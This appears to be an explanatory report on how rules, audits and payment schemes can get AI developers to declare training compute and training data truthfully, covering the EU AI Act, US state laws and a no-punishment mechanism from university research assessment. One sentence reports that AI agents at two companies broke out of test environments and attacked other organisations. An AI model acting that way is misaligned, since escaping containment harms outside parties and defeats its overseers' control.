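# Honest reporting of compute and training data by AI developers when checks carry no penalty

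## Declaring, checking and settling: the basic terms

AI developers increasingly have to tell public authorities facts that at first only the developers know, such as how much computation went into training a model and which data they used. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations but the Commission believed it used 8 × 10²⁴. The developer would escape these costly duties, so the problem is how to get it to report the true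 number.

Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules for people who hold private information and look after their own interests. For some settings, theorists in this field have found rules under which nobody can gain by lying, even though there is no penalty for a wrong declaration. A third party checks what people declared, and payments depend on what the check finds. In *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems*, Greco and Scarcello (2014) proved such a result for dividing goods among people who can also receive or pay money. Whether the idea carries over to AI developers depends largely on what the checker can see and on what counts as a penalty.

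### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Most are floating-point operations, a standard way of calculating with fractions, so the usual unit is the FLOP. People often confuse training compute with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a thousand chips would need about a year to reach the EU threshold. In practice they would need longer, because chips seldom sustain their rated speed.

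Regulators use compute as a trigger because it gives an early, easily obtained hint of what a model will be able to do. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins. More compute also costs more, so a compute threshold keeps small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, could confirm the amount without seeing trade secrets. They recommend using compute only as a first filter and testing the model itself to decide which safety measures it needs.

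The main weakness is that better training methods get more capability from the same compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

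Until then outsiders had been guessing. The large laboratories generally keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish conceded that publishing Anthropic's had a downside. A few days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The two men were describing different sets of models, so both could be right. But a regulator relying on outside estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is the difference between the EU's threshold and the 10²⁶ that California uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. It offers figures on how the company divides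 its compute and a plan to let outside evaluators monitor them.

The number also depends on which stages of training are counted, and Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring it. They wanted to count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent. The AI Act's recitals include the later stages, and Erben and colleagues would count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to changes in a released model's parameters. McCandlish's figure needed a clarification that it covered training after the main run, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. So a developer can declare a wrong figure by lying, or by counting in good faith under a different convention.

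### What it means for a rule to be truthful

In mechanism design, each participant knows a private fact, called a type, and makes a declaration about it that may be false. Someone then makes a decision based on the declarations. The settlement that follows is the set of payments or obligations each participant ends up with.

Greco and Scarcello give a small example of how this goes wrong. Two people are to share eight goods, at most three each, and a planner wants to divide them so that their total value is as high as possible. The planner knows only the values that the two people declare. If both are honest, two divisions tie for the highest total, 51. In one, the first person gets goods worth 25 to her and the second gets 26, and in the other the amounts are reversed. The planner might pick either, but the first person can remove the risk of getting 25 by understating the value of two of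 the goods. Only the division that gives her 26 then has the highest declared total.

In this version the lie only moves one unit of value from one person to the other. But if one of the second person's goods is worth 6 to him instead of 8, the same lie leads the planner to a division worth 49 in total, which is no longer the best available. A later inspection might not expose the lie, because nobody receives the two understated goods, and a verifier who examines only the goods that people received will never learn what those two were worth.

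A rule is truthful when nobody can gain by declaring falsely, whatever the others declare. Write *t* for a person's true facts, *d* for any other declaration that person could make, and *o* for the declarations of everyone else. The requirement is that

u(*t*, *o*) ≥ u(*d*, *o*) for every *d* and every *o*,

where u is what the person ends up with, the value of the decision to them plus any payment. Economists then call truth-telling a dominant strategy. It is a demanding standard, since honesty has to be the best course even when the others are lying or have made mistakes. In one respect it is lenient, though. The sign is "at least as good as", so a rule passes even if a liar would do exactly as well as an honest person. The planner's rule in the example fails, because declaring falsely guarantees 26 where honesty might bring only 25. Payments are the usual repair.

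### The order of events

A developer first declares its training compute, and the regulator uses that declaration to decide which duties apply. A verifier, meaning a third party able to measure the facts, then checks the declaration. Finally, the settlement determines what the developer owes or receives.

Greco and Scarcello group these steps into two phases, with the declarations and the division of goods in the first and the verification and payments in the second. Checking comes late in their setting because the verifier can measure a good only once somebody has it, or because examining everything beforehand would take too much time or money. A false declaration can therefore influence the decision at the second step, even if the settlement is later based entirely on verified facts.

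For compute, the declaration may come even earlier. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers should notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. The final figure does not exist yet, so an honest developer can only give a forecast.

### Kinds of verification

Full verification means that, before the settlement, the verifier correctly measures every fact that affects it. The verifier need not know anything else. Greco and Scarcello's verifier never sees the unallocated goods, but their payment rule still works because the payments don't depend on those goods. For training compute, a regulator would have full verification if it could count every relevant operation on every chip that a developer owned or rented.

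That example involves two separate jobs, which Erben and colleagues distinguish. One is to confirm the amount of compute a developer declares for a training run, and the other is to establish that the developer carried out no undeclared runs. A regulator that can do only the first has partial verification, which means it can detect some false declarations but will miss others, however often it checks. It could catch a developer that overstates or understates the compute for a known run, but not one that trains part of a model on chips nobody knows about. Greco and Scarcello explain that in the older theoretical work, partial verification usually meant that people could lie only in certain directions, for instance by declaring values below the true ones, and that the verifier could catch those lies.

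Random audits differ from partial verification in that any declaration in the pool might be checked, but only with some probability. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work and regularly publish how much of it goes into making models more capable. Each disclosure would also describe some of the projects the company had classed as other work (the proposal mentions 30), drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. A mislabelled project that used twice as much compute as another would be about twice as likely to be drawn.

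Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, compare three deliberately crude rules for students who grade their own home exam. The teacher could retest everyone and give zero to anyone whose report was wrong. The teacher could also test nobody and give everyone full marks, which removes any reason to lie but makes the reports uninformative. Or the teacher could retest a tiny share of students at random and threaten an enormous penalty for anyone caught misreporting. The less often the teacher checks, the larger the threatened penalty has to be.

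In all three rules the retest is reliable, but many real checks are not. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns a check on whether the electric current flowing into a chip fits the work its operator has declared. Such a check needs a threshold of mismatch for raising an alarm. A low threshold will flag honest operators, and a high one will let some false declarations pass. Meir and colleagues treat noisy checks as a separate problem, much harder than that of perfect checks, even though the noisy results in their model average out to the truth. The kinds of verification can also occur together, as when an inspector visits a few data centres at random, uses an imperfect instrument and cannot find undeclared sites.

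### Responses to a wrong declaration

If a check reveals that the developer in the earlier example used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after declaring 8 × 10²⁴, the regulator could respond in four ways.

| Response | What happens to the developer | No punishment in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The regulator puts the verified figure in place of the declared one, and the developer has the duties it would have had anyway | Yes |
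| Withheld reward | The developer also misses a benefit, say a faster review, that it would have received had it declared correctly | No |
| Loss of the thing claimed | The exemption that the developer obtained with the low figure ends | Yes here, though not always |
| Fine | The developer pays money on top of taking up its duties | No |

The strict sense comes from Greco and Scarcello. A rule uses no punishment if, with the decision and everyone else's declarations held fixed, it pays each person the same amount whether that person declared truly or falsely. They describe this as payment under a presumption of innocence, because measurements contain errors and people misjudge their own facts, so a mismatch does not prove an attempt to cheat. A liar may still end up worse off under such a rule if the lie led to a worse decision, but the rule adds no further loss for the mismatch itself.

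When a developer loses something it claimed, the loss can be either a correction or a punishment. Our developer had no right to the exemption at 3 × 10²⁵, and an honest developer with the same model would never have had it, so withdrawing it is a correction. Suppose another developer used 8 × 10²⁴ and declared 2 × 10²⁴, both below the threshold. If the regulator withdraws the exemption because the declaration was wrong, it punishes the developer, even if no money changes hands, because the true figure qualified for the exemption.

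Withheld rewards cause the most confusion, because people don't usually think of them as penalties. Meir and colleagues use the term limited liability for a rule under which someone caught lying can lose the reward and nothing more. Suppose a student deserves 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 but reports 0.8. Correcting the report would give the student 0.7, whereas the rule that retests everyone gives the student zero. Losing that 0.7 is a penalty for the false report, and it can deter lying just as a fine of the same size would. A scheme with limited liability and no fines can therefore still fall outside the strict definition.

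Correction can itself harm an honest developer when the check makes errors. If a developer truthfully declares 9 × 10²⁴ and the instrument reads 1.1 × 10²⁵, correcting the record replaces a right number with a wrong one and imposes duties that should not apply. The developer loses money even though nobody has punished it.

The larger difficulty is that correction alone weakens the incentive to be honest when the verifier can miss false declarations. Say the extra duties would cost our developer $10 million, and the verifier has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the true figure in time to impose them in full. An honest declaration costs $10 million. A false one, with correction as the only consequence, costs $3 million on average. If detection were certain, the two would cost the same and the developer would gain nothing by lying. At 30 per cent, a developer that cared only about money would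 have to face a fine of a little over $23 million, on top of the duties, before honesty became cheaper.

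## What AI developers must declare, and what follows a wrong answer

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to send the authorities a compute figure for their largest models. California also uses a compute threshold, but developers there determine for themselves whether they have crossed it and don't file a figure. New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act have their own thresholds. Both the EU and California require developers to publish some information about their training data. The table gives the main duties as they stood in early December 2026.

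| Duty | Who declares what | When and to whom | Who checks, and how | Cost of a false or incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP: estimated compute and how they estimated it | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will; to the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office, by requesting documents and evaluating models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
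| EU technical documentation | Developers of general-purpose models, except many open-source ones: training process, data, compute | On request; to the AI Office and national authorities | As above | As above |
| EU training summary | All developers of general-purpose models: main sources of training content | By the model's release; to the public | As above | As above |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP: a report on each new model; the largest also publish a safety framework | At release and at intervals; to the public and the state's emergency services office | The Attorney General, through the courts | Up to $1 million per violation, for the largest developers only |
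| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians: a summary of training datasets | Before release; to the public | No dedicated checker | No penalty of its own |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP: safety framework and incidents | From 1 January 2027; to the public and a new state office | The new office and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
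| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP that meet further criteria: results of their risk management | Since 22 January 2026; to the science ministry | The ministry, by inquiries and corrective orders | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order; no fines until at least January 2027 |

### Notifying the European Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP or after the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first. The developer will usually know before the model passes the threshold, because the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts.

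A developer that plans to use 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has two weeks from making that estimate to notify the Commission, and may have to do so before it has trained anything. One that plans to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to notify yet, but it must keep counting compute for the life of the model, because the Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model. If an update a year after release would take the total past the threshold, the two weeks start when the developer learns this.

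The notification gives the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explains how the developer calculated it, including any approximations. The Commission accepts some margin of error. It can check the developer's arithmetic from the notification, but it needs other evidence to check the inputs, such as how many chips ran and for how long.

Developers below the threshold send no notification, so a developer can try to hide a large model by staying silent. The Commission may still learn of the model from its scientific panel of independent experts, which can issue alerts, or from companies that build products on the model, which have a right to complain. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, and a rival might notice that one is missing.

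If the Commission finds a model that should have been on the list, it can designate that model. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. This backdating is a correction rather than a punishment, but the developer may also be fined. Backdating can't fully undo the advantage of not reporting the model, because a developer that has already released it can't go back and assess its risks before release.

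The rules can also make one company's declaration depend on a figure that another company hasn't disclosed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original developer keeps its compute figure private, the modifying company has to guess the threshold.

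### Contesting the presumption

A model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can argue, along with its notification, that the model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof and would normally try to show, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission strongly advises adding other information that bears on capability, such as the number of parameters and the training techniques. It will not accept the argument that safety measures have dealt with the risk, because developers of models with systemic risk have to take those measures anyway.

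The developer's arguments to the Commission are in effect a second declaration, about capability instead of compute. The developer again knows more than the regulator and gains from a low figure, since a poor test score helps its case. The rules limit what it can gain in the meantime, because its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when the Commission informs the developer.

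If an acceptance turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission may reverse its decision. If the developer would not have qualified for the exemption on the true facts, the reversal only removes an exemption it should not have had. The developer could still be fined for the misleading information itself.

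### Documentation and training data

The AI Act also requires a record of compute for many models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Under Article 53, the developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, which the Commission says covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The developer hands this over only when the authorities ask. If the AI Office suspected that a model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP without its developer declaring any figure, this documentation would be an obvious first request.

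Open-source developers are exempt from this documentation unless their model poses systemic risk. A developer that wrongly believes its open model is below the threshold will therefore also believe that it doesn't need the documentation. The AI Office can still ask for other information, but it may have less documentation to review.

The Commission has the power to specify how developers should measure and calculate the quantities in the documentation, so that their figures are comparable and verifiable. A common method would remove some good-faith disagreements over which stages of training count.

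Developers of open-source models are not exempt from the duty to publish a summary of training content. The summary serves people outside government. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary gives the example of copyright holders, who can use it to find out whether a developer may have used their work and, if so, to exercise their rights. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported when the official template appeared that it calls for a list of the websites that supplied the most data. Larger developers must list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content they took from each.

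The owner of a small website may learn nothing from a truthful summary, because the developer doesn't have to name sites outside the top tenth, even if it used them. For the same reason, the owner would find it hard to recognise a false summary.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

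If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can demand source code, the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces) and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

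These powers are better suited to checking what a model can do than how much compute went into it. The regulation mentions the infrastructure that hosts a model but not the data centres where it was trained, although its wording leaves room for other kinds of access. To check a compute figure, the Commission would probably rely mainly on records the developer supplies.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer only if it intentionally or negligently supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refused access to a model or broke the Act's other rules. A developer that estimated its compute carefully and still got it wrong should owe no fine, though it would have to meet any duties it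 had missed.

Before fining anyone, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day the conduct stopped if it continued. Each step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of about ten years. In urgent cases, where a model risks serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings.

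In an early use of these powers, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026, after AI agents at both companies had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing.

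The Commission may also lack the staff to check many declarations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the EU's AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by 12 to 16 months. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it rolled back nothing already in force, so it left the duties to declare compute and training data in place.

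### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report covering, for example, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every developer the law covers, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

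Developers don't have to state in any of these documents how much compute a model used. A developer that wrongly places a model below 10²⁶ therefore makes no false declaration about compute. It only fails to publish a report that perhaps nobody expected. This matters in practice because, by Sam McCandlish's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside California's definition, and the public learned this only because he chose to tell them.

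SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars the largest developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The prohibition excludes good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, and only against the largest developers.

At $1 million per violation, that penalty is small compared with the costs a developer might avoid. In the earlier example, a false declaration saved $10 million if nobody discovered it. If discovery brought the full $10 million in duties plus a $1 million fine, honesty would be cheaper only when the chance of discovery was above 91 per cent. Under the EU's maximum, a company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, and a chance of just over 3 per cent would be enough to make honesty cheaper. Regulators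 seldom impose the maximum, and California could count several violations, so the real gap may be narrower.

AB 2013, California's law on training data, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. The law contains no penalty, but the state could try to enforce it through its unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

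Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law would violate the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets without compensation and compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The dispute shows that, regardless of penalties, a developer may object to giving a truthful answer because competitors can read it.

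### New York and South Korea

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to follow California's law closely. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the largest developers.

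South Korea relies more on corrective orders. Its AI Basic Act requires developers above the compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If a developer fails to do so, the ministry can investigate and order it to comply. A developer that disobeys the order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

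### Federal rules in the United States

For about fifteen months, the US government asked for more information about compute than the EU does now. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. Inspectors could have used a list of these clusters to look for undeclared training runs.

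President Biden's AI order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which wilfully refusing to supply information can lead to a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring the reports every quarter, but never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a licensing system in practice, partly because the government also used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Congress had passed none of the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI by 4 December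 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Where the law checks without punishing

South Korea's rules on compute come closest to carrying no penalty at all. The ministry has said that it will impose no fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026, and that it will hold off on investigations during that period except after grave harm. Even after that, a developer that obeys its first corrective order pays no fine, and this leniency has no time limit. Like other rules that rely on correction alone, it weakens the incentive to declare a model that the ministry might miss, because a developer that is caught can still comply without being fined.

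The EU had a similar period from 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, when developers already had to notify the Commission but the Commission could not fine them. The AI Office treated companies that had signed the EU's code of practice as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out all their commitments immediately. It spent the year receiving information and holding what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, meant to improve how developers assess and reduce risks.

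That year worked more as a correction period than as an amnesty, because the Commission had announced that from August 2026 it would enforce the rules, with fines, against developers that were still not fully compliant. A developer that had filed too low a figure in September 2025 therefore had about eleven months to correct it before risking a fine. A firm deadline gives even a dishonest developer a reason to correct its report, which an open-ended promise of leniency would not.

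Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission accepts that some information about these models' training data may be missing or disproportionately hard to recover. In that case, the developer must disclose and justify the gap in its public summary. Inventing an answer to fill the gap could count as supplying misleading information.

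The closest permanent arrangement in the AI Act is in Article 93. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it demands changes. If the developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Act sets no time limit for the dialogue or the commitments. This procedure settles concerns about a model's risks, but it includes no promise to forgive a false compute figure. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks a binding commitment or if the decision to close the case was based on misleading information.

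California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is permanent too. It protects developers who make honest mistakes but still allows penalties for lies, much as the EU's requirement of intention or negligence does. Both rules require someone to judge the developer's state of mind or the care it took, which a pure correction rule does not.

### What a developer gains by declaring

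In the EU, developers get the clearest legal benefits from following the code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out how they can meet their duties. The European Commission focuses on whether developers that follow the code keep to it. Others have to show by their own means that they meet their duties, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. If a developer has carried out commitments under the code, the Commission may also reduce any fine.

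Developers can sign only some of the code's chapters, but they lose the benefits of the chapters they don't sign. In 2025 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any. According to the European Commission, most developers of the most advanced models have signed.

Developers receive these benefits for following the code, and none depends directly on whether a compute figure is correct. A developer that signed the code and declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁵ would keep them as long as nobody discovered the error.

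One advantage of notifying the Commission is that the developer can contest the classification immediately. If the Commission instead designates a model on its own initiative, using the criteria listed in the Act, the developer must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider, and must then offer new reasons. A developer that expects to be found out and believes it has a good case therefore has some incentive to notify.

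When an open-source developer's model passes the threshold and counts as posing systemic risk, the developer loses its exemption from the documentation rules and takes on the duties that apply to all such models. It therefore has more to gain from reporting a low figure than a developer of a closed model, which has to keep the documentation either way.

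## A payment rule that checks declarations and penalises none

Most of the AI laws described above threaten fines for false declarations. Greco and Scarcello found a way to assess research at Italian universities without such penalties. They published it as a preprint in 2012 and, with an important correction, as a journal article in 2014.

### The Italian research assessment

In 2012 ANVUR, the Italian agency that evaluates universities, set out to assess the research each university had produced from 2004 to 2010. Researchers first rated their own papers using the agency's published criteria. Each university then used the ratings to choose up to three papers per researcher. It could submit a co-authored paper under only one of its researchers' names. The agency scored the submitted papers, and the government would base part of each university's funding on its total score.

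A university needed honest ratings to submit its best papers, but its researchers also cared about their own credit. The agency planned to score every department too, and had not said how to divide a university's total among the papers' authors. In their preprint, Greco and Scarcello report that most researchers expected the simplest method, in which each person keeps the scores of the papers submitted under his or her name. That method gives co-authors a reason to compete for a paper even when the university doesn't care which of them gets it.

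Greco (2016), in the conference talk *Mechanisms with Verification and Fair Allocation Problems*, reported that researchers responded by rating only as many papers as they had to submit, which in effect gave all their other papers a low rating. Co-authors also agreed on who would claim which paper, and sometimes settled conflicts by rank.

A university could have threatened to score anyone zero whose ratings differed from the agency's. Greco and Scarcello thought this politically hopeless. Some researchers had already announced a boycott because they disagreed with the criteria. The agency could also ask other academics to review a paper, and they might disagree with an honest author. Penalising professors would have required proof of bad faith and led to endless disputes.

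### Two researchers and eight papers

A penalty would also have missed one of the most useful lies, which the first section outlined. In the full example, researcher r1 wrote papers p1 to p5 and researcher r2 wrote p4 to p8, so they share p4 and p5. Each researcher may submit three papers.

| Paper | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 | p6 | p7 | p8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
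| Written by | r1 | r1 | r1 | both | both | r2 | r2 | r2 |

The best six papers are the two 10s, the three 8s and any one of the 7s, for a total of 51 points. If the university picks p2 or p3 as the last paper, r1 gets 25 points and r2 gets 26. If it picks p6, r1 submits both shared papers and gets 26. So r1 rates p2 and p3 at only 2 points each, and the university picks p6. Since the agency never sees p2 or p3, even a very large penalty would not deter r1.

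Other simple methods of dividing the total have similar problems. Suppose co-authors split the score of a shared paper equally, regardless of whose name it is submitted under. Then r1 can gain by overrating p2 and p3 at 9 points each. The university submits p1, p2 and p3 for r1 and, say, p5, p7 and p8 for r2. r1 gets 24 points plus half of p5, or 28 in all, compared with the 25 that honesty might have brought. The university's total falls to 50. If the university instead divided its total in proportion to people's ratings of all their papers, everyone would have a reason to overrate everything, including papers that the agency would never score.

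### The rule

In the journal version, Greco and Scarcello's rule credits each researcher with what he or she adds to the university's result, regardless of whose name is on a submission.

1. The researchers declare their ratings, and the university submits the set of papers with the highest declared total.
2. The agency scores the submitted papers.
3. The university takes one researcher, *i*, and considers every group of researchers that includes *i*. For each group, it finds the best way to assign the submitted papers to the members, within the limit of three each. It values *i*'s papers at the agency's scores and everyone else's at the declared ratings.
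4. It repeats the calculation for the same group without *i*. The difference is what *i* adds to that group.
5. It takes a weighted average of these differences over all the groups. The result is ξᵢ (the Greek letter xi).
6. It pays *i* the amount ξᵢ minus the agency's total score for the papers submitted under *i*'s name. If the answer is negative, *i* pays.

In symbols, the payment is

pᵢ = ξᵢ − vᵢ, where ξᵢ = Σ w(C) × [V(C) − V(C without *i*)].

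Here vᵢ is the verified score of what *i* received, V(C) is the value of the best assignment for group C in step 3, and the sum runs over all groups that include *i*. If there are *n* researchers and C has *c* members, the weight w(C) is (*n* − *c*)! (*c* − 1)! / *n*!.

These weights come from the Shapley value, a 1953 method of dividing joint earnings. If the researchers enter a room one at a time in random order, each gets credit for what he or she adds to the people already there. The weight of a group is the chance that *i* enters after the group's other members and before everyone else. With two researchers, *i* is equally likely to enter first or second, so each group has a weight of one half.

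Researcher *i* keeps vᵢ and receives ξᵢ − vᵢ, so the total is always ξᵢ. Researchers therefore have no reason to care whose name a shared paper goes under.

### The example under the rule

Alone, r1 could submit p1, p4 and p5, worth 26 points. The two researchers together can reach 51, and r2 alone could reach 26, so r1 adds 25. The average of 26 and 25 gives r1 25.5, and the same calculation gives r2 25.5. If the university submits a set that gives r1 25 points and r2 26, r2 passes half a point to r1.

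Now suppose r1 underrates p2 and p3, as before. The university submits p1, p4, p5, p6, p7 and p8. With these papers, r1 and r2 could each still reach 26 alone, and together they reach 51. So r1 again ends up with 25.5 and gains nothing by lying.

The lie does harm if p7 is worth 6 instead of 8. The best total is then 50, but the lie makes the university submit p7 in place of a paper worth 7, and the total falls to 49. (Both versions of the paper compare this 49 with 51, which is the best total only when p7 is worth 8.)

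| | p7 worth 8, r1 honest | p7 worth 8, r1 underrates p2 and p3 | p7 worth 6, r1 honest | p7 worth 6, r1 underrates p2 and p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score of submitted papers | 51 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| What r1 could reach alone | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| What r1 adds to r2 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| r1's result under the rule | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25 | 24.5 |
| r1's result if each keeps their own papers' scores | 25 or 26 | 26 | 24 or 25 | 26 |

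When p7 is worth 6, the lie causes a loss of one point, which r1 and r2 share equally under the rule. Each loses half a point, although r2 did nothing wrong.

r1 doesn't gain by overrating papers either. If r1 rates p2 and p3 at 9 and the university submits the same six papers as before, r1 ends up with 24.5 instead of 25.5. The agency scores both papers at 7, which reveals the exaggeration this time, but r1 loses the point only because the university submitted a worse set of papers.

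The split between r1 and r2 is equal because they contribute equally. If p8 were worth 110, r2 would end up with 125.5 and r1 would still have 25.5.

### The no-punishment condition

The journal version states the no-punishment condition from the first section in symbols. If π stands for the papers that the university submits and the names it submits them under, and *t*, *d* and *o* again stand for *i*'s true ratings, *i*'s declared ratings and the others' declarations, it requires that

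pᵢ(π, *d*, *o*) = pᵢ(π, *t*, *o*) for every π, *d* and *o*.

In other words, replacing *i*'s declaration with the truth would leave the payment unchanged.

The preprint presents the same condition as a theorem about its own rule, but the rule as printed there violates it. In step 3, the university assigns papers to each group by declared ratings, including *i*'s own, and uses the agency's scores for *i* only afterwards, to calculate the assignment's total value.

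Suppose that r1 rates p2 at 9 instead of 7. The university submits p1, p2, p4, p5, p7 and p8, as it might well have done anyway. To find out what r1 could reach alone, the preprint's method takes the three submitted papers that r1 rated highest, which are p1, p2 and one of the shared papers. Their true value is 25, but r1 could have reached 26 with both shared papers. Because of the wrong rating alone, r1 ends up with 25 instead of 25.5.

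The journal version corrects this by calculating the assignments separately for each researcher, using that researcher's verified scores from the start. The wrong rating of p2 is no longer used to calculate r1's payment, and r1 gets 25.5.

### Why a lie never gains

The proof uses the following fact. If the university submits the best set of papers for all its researchers together under some list of ratings, then any smaller group of them could do as well under those ratings with only the submitted papers as with every paper its members wrote. In the example, every set worth 51 contains the best three papers for r1 alone and the best three for r2 alone.

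A group never needs an unsubmitted paper to do as well as it can. When one member takes such a paper and gives up another, a second member takes the one given up, and so on until somebody drops a paper altogether. Greco and Scarcello show that some of these people could instead take the papers they have in the university's own selection and be no worse off. Otherwise the university would have done better to submit the outside paper, and its selection would not have been the best.

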